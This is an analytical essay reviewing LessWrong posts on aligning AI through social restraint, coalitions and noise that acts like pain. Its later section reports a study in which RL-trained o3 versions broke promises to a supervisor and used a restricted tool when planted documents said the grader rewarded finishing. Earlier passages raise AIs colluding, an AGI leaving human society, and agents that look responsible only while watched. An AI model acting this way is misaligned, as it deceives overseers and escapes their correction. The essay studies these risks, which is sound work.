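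Competition can leave more than one winner. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) points to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common, which lets many species coexist. The political equivalent is a coalition against whoever is taking over. If AI systems and their owners restrained one another in this way, diversity could last without a world ruler. But the coalition would protect the balance between its members, and would have little reason to defend a village's customs or people who couldn't contribute to the fight.

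Another commenter thought that AI would make conservative rules less useful by making resources abundant. Strict loyalty and proven methods matter to a group fighting for survival, but not to one that has plenty. Manheim replied that people want scarcity and conflict, and would find new things to compete for. He noted that people now see internet access and laundry machines, once impossible luxuries, as minimal requirements. That is a good reason to expect rivalry to continue, but strict loyalty and proven methods may not suit competition over new things.

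### Why people put up with one another

Noosphere89 raised the most damaging objection and gave it as the reason for downvoting Part 1. People with clashing values mostly live together because they depend on one another. For most people, the alternative to living in society is so bad that they put up with a lot of disagreement to avoid it. Negotiators call what a party can get by walking away its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Society can also stop almost any individual who breaks its rules, since no one person rules alone. An AGI might be able to manage without people and overpower whoever tried to enforce the rules.

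An invented example, which doesn't come from the comments, shows how much this could change. Say that cooperating is worth 10 to an agent and going alone is worth 2. The agent will bear up to 8 in costs to stay, for instance by following rules it dislikes. If going alone is worth 9, it will bear only 1. In general, an agent stays as long as

*d* ≤ *C* − *A*

where *d* is the cost of putting up with others, *C* is the value of cooperating and *A* is the value of going alone.

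The gap also determines who has to compromise. If people still get only 2 by going alone, they will give up as much as 8 to keep cooperating, while the AGI will give up only 1. In a dispute where one side has to give up 5, the people will give way. If the AGI could get 12 by going alone, perhaps because it would gain the land and energy that people use, it would leave even if it had to give up nothing to cooperate.

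In a separate post, Noosphere89 argues that human labour could become worthless, or worse than worthless if adding a person to an AI company made it less productive. The post quotes a scenario by another LessWrong user, dr_s, in which about 10,000 people own all the automated labour, trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. The machines do what their owners want, and the danger is that the owners no longer need anybody else. Noosphere89 also argues that if alignment succeeds, one person could rule alone by automating the police and armed forces, which would normally check a ruler's power.

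One reading of history supports this. A comment on *Varieties of Doom* suggests that humanism arose because ordinary people had become economically and militarily valuable, and that full automation would reverse the incentive. Incentives can't explain all human decency, since people also look after infants and the dying, but that care draws on dispositions an AI may not have.

The objection matters so much because Rachum takes human society as his model. His hierarchy experiment depends on a similar condition, since its agents yielded only because a clash was worse for them. If a clash were less bad than yielding for one agent, that agent would do better to insist on the prize whatever its opponent did. It would then always end up dominant, and the others would learn to yield.

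Designers could try to keep AI systems dependent, which in the example means keeping *A* low. Noosphere89 once asked whether ensuring that no single AI could do everything would solve alignment. Other users were sceptical. One replied that a capable system could replace whatever people supplied, perhaps so gradually that no single step looked drastic. Another wrote that AIs checking each other would form a collective, which people would still have to align. A third raised the risk of collusion, since AIs that shared a single goal might not inform on each other.

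Noosphere89 now favours making AI value people for their own sake, even when they have no economic use. Suppose this adds 5 to the value of cooperating in the example. An agent that could get 9 by going alone would then accept losses of up to 6, instead of 1, to keep cooperating. This would solve the problem, but developers would first have to give AI the right values, or get those values to emerge from the agents' social life, as Rachum hopes.

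Manheim didn't reply to the objection in the comments, but he and Rachum concede much of it in Part 2, where they write that people won't stay in control indefinitely after building AI smarter than themselves. They think building it now would be a mistake. If it happens anyway, they would accept a future in which AI keeps people comfortable in a kind of retirement home, which they consider far from ideal but much better than what they expect.

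Their proposals are more convincing for the period before that. Rachum and Manheim suggest that social restraints could help people work with AI at or slightly above the human level before anyone has solved alignment, though they call this deeply unsafe. AI systems at that stage would still need people to build chips, run power stations and repair equipment. People could refuse, so a system would have some reason to respect vetoes and expiring permissions. How long the restraints lasted would depend on how quickly AI took over this work.

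### Getting an AI to follow any aim

Seth Herd, who has written about the difference between aligning AI to values and aligning it to its developers' intentions, thought the posts addressed the less urgent problem of what an AGI should aim for. His reason was that nobody yet knows how to make it reliably pursue any aim. He expected developers to choose instruction-following because it offers substantial corrigibility. People can correct a mistake by giving the AI a new instruction, whereas developers have to get the values right the first time if the AI acts on values of its own.

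Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which calls arguing about what a friendly AI should want "easy, fun, and distracting" when there is no technical solution.

Manheim replied that the two problems are harder to separate than he used to think, because the methods developers use to align language models already build in values. He also called instruction-following deeply worrying as a target, arguing that it doesn't determine what happens in the end and doesn't guarantee corrigibility, especially when people lack meaningful oversight. Herd agreed that it was worrying but said developers would use it anyway. Manheim answered that this left out what people would like to happen instead.

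His first reply partly answers the objection. If training methods shape an AI's values whether or not developers intend it, developers can't put off deciding which values they want. But the reply doesn't show how to make an AI accept a responsibility any more reliably than a goal. A system could learn to look responsible while someone is checking, just as it could learn to look obedient. Rachum and Manheim acknowledge in Part 2 that their approach would still face several core alignment problems, and they leave a possible mechanism to their third post.

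## The proposal to build empathy from pain and conflict

Rachum and Manheim describe a possible mechanism in the third post, *12 Angry Agents, or: A Plan for AI Empathy*, published on 14 October 2025. They propose that AI agents should have conflicts like those in a jury room, and that the agents will need something like pain to learn empathy from them.

### From a jury room to resonance

The proposal's example is *12 Angry Men*, a 1957 film about a jury that must decide whether a teenage boy murdered his father. If they find him guilty, he will be sentenced to death. At first, every juror except juror 8 votes to convict. The evidence includes testimony that the boy threatened to kill his father hours before the murder. Juror 8 challenges the evidence and asks juror 3 why he is so keen to convict. Juror 3 loses control, lunges across the table and shouts "I'll kill you!" He doesn't mean it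 literally, so the boy may not have meant his threat literally either.

Rachum and Manheim think the jurors came to understand the boy because their own quarrels had begun to resemble his. They extend agonistic democracy to the courtroom, and argue that juries work because jurors both reason and clash with each other.

Rachum and Manheim call the effect resonance, after the way a vibrating guitar string sets off another string of the same frequency. Resonance needs at least two pairs, so that what A does to B causes C to do the same to D. In the film, the boy threatens his father, and juror 3 threatens juror 8. Each juror's mind contains a third pair, made up of one part that explodes with anger and another that has felt somebody else's anger. They suggest that these inner parts relate to one another as people in a group do, which is why a quarrel across the table can change how a juror sees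 the boy.

A physicist can measure the frequencies of strings and predict which one will respond. Rachum and Manheim offer no such measure for relationships, so it is hard to say in advance which quarrels should produce empathy. Anger also spreads through a mob by something like resonance. Juror 3 is an awkward case for the argument. He has fallen out with his own son, so his situation resembles the dead father's, and for most of the film this makes him want to convict. He is in more pain than anyone else in the room, yet he is the last to change his vote.

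The outburst is also evidence that people make threats they don't intend to carry out, and a juror who felt nothing could have drawn the same conclusion. Rachum and Manheim acknowledge that some jurors yield to calm argument and others to intense peer pressure. At the start, when the vote was eleven to one, the peer pressure favored executing the boy.

### Pain as noise

Rachum and Manheim argue that empathy requires feeling another's pain, so agents need an equivalent of pain to resonate with each other. They think a negative reward is a start but not enough. They consider the most important property of pain to be that it makes living things perform worse. A toothache makes it harder to concentrate and be pleasant, and people get defensive when a colleague insults their work. There are exceptions, such as a weightlifter who lifts more when angry. Rachum and Manheim want agents that behave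 as if they were in pain, and leave aside whether the agents would feel anything.

Their thought experiment has two agents in a game about as rich as Minecraft. Each sees only part of the game and can help or hinder the other. The agents train together for many episodes with opponent shaping, and each develops a theory of mind, a model of what the other perceives, wants and will do.

Whenever an agent's reward falls below a threshold, the program adds random noise to its neural network. A lower reward brings more noise. The noise might also continue for a number of steps after the reward recovers, and fade exponentially. Rachum and Manheim mention switching off some of the neurons as an alternative. They don't give a formula, but one that fits their description is

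σₜ = max(*k*(τ − *r*ₜ), λσₜ₋₁)

where σₜ is the size of the noise at step *t*, *r*ₜ is the reward, τ is the threshold, *k* sets how much a low reward hurts, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the pain fades.

An invented example, which isn't in the post, shows how this would affect an agent. Suppose the agent gives a score to each of two actions and takes the one with the higher score. The better action leads by 1. Pain adds normally distributed noise to that gap, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the agent chooses wrongly whenever the noise is below −1:

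| Noise (σ) | Chance of choosing the worse action |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 31% |

With more noise the chance approaches 50%, at which point the agent might as well toss a coin.

Mistakes can lower the reward and bring more noise, which Rachum and Manheim call a vicious cycle. Suppose a painful event sets σ to 2, σ halves at every step, and any mistake resets it to 2. The agent then has a 43% chance of making at least one mistake before the noise dies away. It makes about 0.76 mistakes on average, including those that follow from other mistakes, while an agent without pain would make none.

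Training might undo much of this. Engineers often add noise to networks or switch off neurons at random during training to make the networks more robust. If an agent learned to scale up its scores until the better action led by 4, noise at σ = 2 would make it choose wrongly only 2% of the time. Designers could scale the noise to the size of the scores, but the agent would still have a reason to find another way around it.

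### What a partner would learn

Suppose that agent B works with agent A and loses 2 points whenever A makes a mistake. B loses about 1.5 points on average from the painful event in the example, so it gains by preventing the event whenever doing so takes fewer points than that. B might learn to handle A carefully and to move dangerous objects out of A's way. If A and B instead compete for the same resource, and B gains 2 points from each of A's mistakes, B gains about 1.5 points by hurting A.

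Rachum and Manheim point out both possibilities and add that A may learn to retaliate until B relents. But pain makes A worse at everything, including retaliation, so an agent that strikes first might face a clumsy response. A manipulative agent can also threaten others with pain, and agents can learn extortion as well as friendship through opponent shaping.

Mixing shared and competitive tasks wouldn't be enough to make B care about A. If B can tell which kind of task it is in, it can learn to protect A in shared tasks and hurt A in competitive ones. B benefits from protecting A in general only if it has to decide before it knows whether it will need A. Even then, if the stakes are equal and protecting A has no other downside, shared tasks must make up more than half the total. B must also be unable to replace A with a partner that suffers less. In the post's design the two agents train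 together throughout, but in a larger society the easiest response to a struggling colleague may be to avoid it.

In a third case, A's performance makes no difference to B, so B has no reason to learn anything about A's pain. People could be in A's position once AI systems no longer need their work.

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what somebody feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Rachum and Manheim mention the distinction but prefer to think in terms of resonance. Their mechanism gives B a reason to develop only cognitive empathy. B learns to predict A's pain, but nothing in the design makes B's own network noisier when A suffers. B could also use those predictions to hurt A.

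Designers could make B care directly by adding *w* times A's reward to B's own. If hurting A gains B an amount *g* and costs A an amount *L*, B will refrain when

*w* > *g*/*L*

For example, if B gains 1.5 and A loses 3, any weight above 0.5 is enough. But then the designer supplies the care, whereas Rachum originally hoped that selfish agents would develop it by living together.

### What pain is for

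One commenter doubted that pain generally makes animals perform worse, because evolution should then have removed it. The commenter suspected that people in pain do worse at much of what they consciously care about but better at protecting themselves from the immediate danger. Another comment described pain as a signal that the animal is in a bad state, and added that evolution drove animals to avoid pain rather than to stop feeling it.

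Rachum and Manheim accepted much of this in their replies. One reply offered the guess that the trade-off was the original reason for pain, but argued that human social life had since developed around it. On this view, degraded performance harms the individual but helps the group, because it would be hard to be friends with somebody who had no insecurities. The other reply was that agents learn less well from positive examples alone, and that a focus on reward neglects learning what not to do.

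The commenters are right that pain prevents injury. People born unable to feel it injure themselves badly because nothing makes them stop. An ordinary RL agent already has this protection, since a low reward teaches it to avoid whatever led to it. The second reply is therefore a good argument for penalties, but not for also adding noise to the agent's network. Noise might help an agent stuck in a bad habit by making it try something else.

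Only the first reply supports the noise itself, since it makes an agent's weakness matter to others. That could be important because a friend's insecurities give you a chance to be kind, and they may trust you more if you take it. But insecurities also give you a chance to be cruel, and human friendship depends on people mostly preferring to be kind. The reply includes no explanation of where agents would get that preference.

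### Kindness, envy and spite

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, which wasn't addressed to Rachum, puts the preference in the brain's innate reward system. It treats the brain as an RL system whose reward function includes hunger, physical pain and dozens of other drives. One of these is a hypothesised "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus, which produces what the post calls Approval Reward. When you and another person are paying attention to each other, you feel good when they seem to feel good and bad when they seem to feel bad. The effect carries over to what you imagine they would think of you, so you can take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching.

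On this account, RL agents would have no such drive unless programmers put it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Rewarding good behaviour from outside wouldn't be a substitute. If somebody secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would come to want people to notice it following them.

The circuit is a hypothesis, and its details are unsettled. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people are born with some concern for others. Rachum and Manheim's agents lack this concern. Evolution produced it in social animals, so designers might try to evolve the agents' reward functions and keep the ones that led to decent groups. That would be a different experiment from training agents with fixed rewards.

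People could have an innate sense of what others feel and still not wish them well. In another LessWrong discussion that was also not about Rachum's proposal, a commenter noted that glimpsing another person's happiness can make an envious person unhappy, and that glimpsing misery can please a spiteful one. If Alice stole your kettle, you might enjoy the thought of her burning her fingers on it, even if she were alone and you never saw her again. Another participant doubted that such reactions use the same part of the mind that predicts one's own feelings. A third suggested that the brain might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and then respond to their feelings with shared happiness or schadenfreude. In the pain example, agent B similarly protects A in a shared task and hurts A in a competitive one.

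### Whether language models care about outcomes

Rachum and Manheim chose RL agents for their jury because they think these agents prefer good outcomes to bad ones, while language models don't really care about outcomes. They write that a language model that beats you at chess won't rate its winning move above one that forfeits the game, because it only predicts the next token, or piece of text.

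They qualify this heavily in a footnote. Developers often follow a language model's initial training with RL, which shapes its behaviour. They mean that the finished model doesn't compute or maximise a reward while it runs, unless somebody adds one. But the same is true of most RL agents. Once training ends, a typical agent's network turns observations into actions without needing a reward. For the pain mechanism to work, somebody would have to keep measuring the reward after deployment with either kind of agent.

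RL can also give a language model something like a stake in being rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. They trained two copies of a version on thousands of invented documents each. One copy's documents claimed that the automated grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor that it would not use the tool.

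The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, reports the results. A version of the model from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as RL went on.

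The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and a released model with safety training might behave differently. Sensitivity to a grader is also not the same as caring about an outcome the way a juror does. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, the contrast between RL agents that care and language models that don't is too sharp. Language models have also picked up some human-like concern for approval by imitating people, and developers could try a version of the jury room with them.

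The experiment also points to a risk in Rachum's project. The late version kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and anyone who saw only those runs might have called it trustworthy. Agents trained to attend to each other's pain could likewise stop doing so if they believed that the game no longer rewarded it.

### The missing steps

Rachum and Manheim call their model of pain crude and "a wild, wild guess". They ask what the rules of the environment should be and what would happen with more than two agents. They also don't know how to get from pain to resonance, from resonance to empathy, or from empathy to decisions in real-world tasks, and they have no plan for experiments to find out.

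In a fairly small first experiment, researchers could train pairs of agents with and without the noise, then give each agent a new partner whose performance didn't affect the agent's reward. If the agents trained with noise took extra steps to spare the new partner pain, and kept doing so as training continued, that would be evidence of something beyond self-interest. If they ignored the new partner, they would have learned only to look after useful partners.

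Rachum has not published such a test. In April 2026, he named two directions he might take next, both in explainability. He might repair Experience Breakdown or look for an objective way to compare explainability methods.
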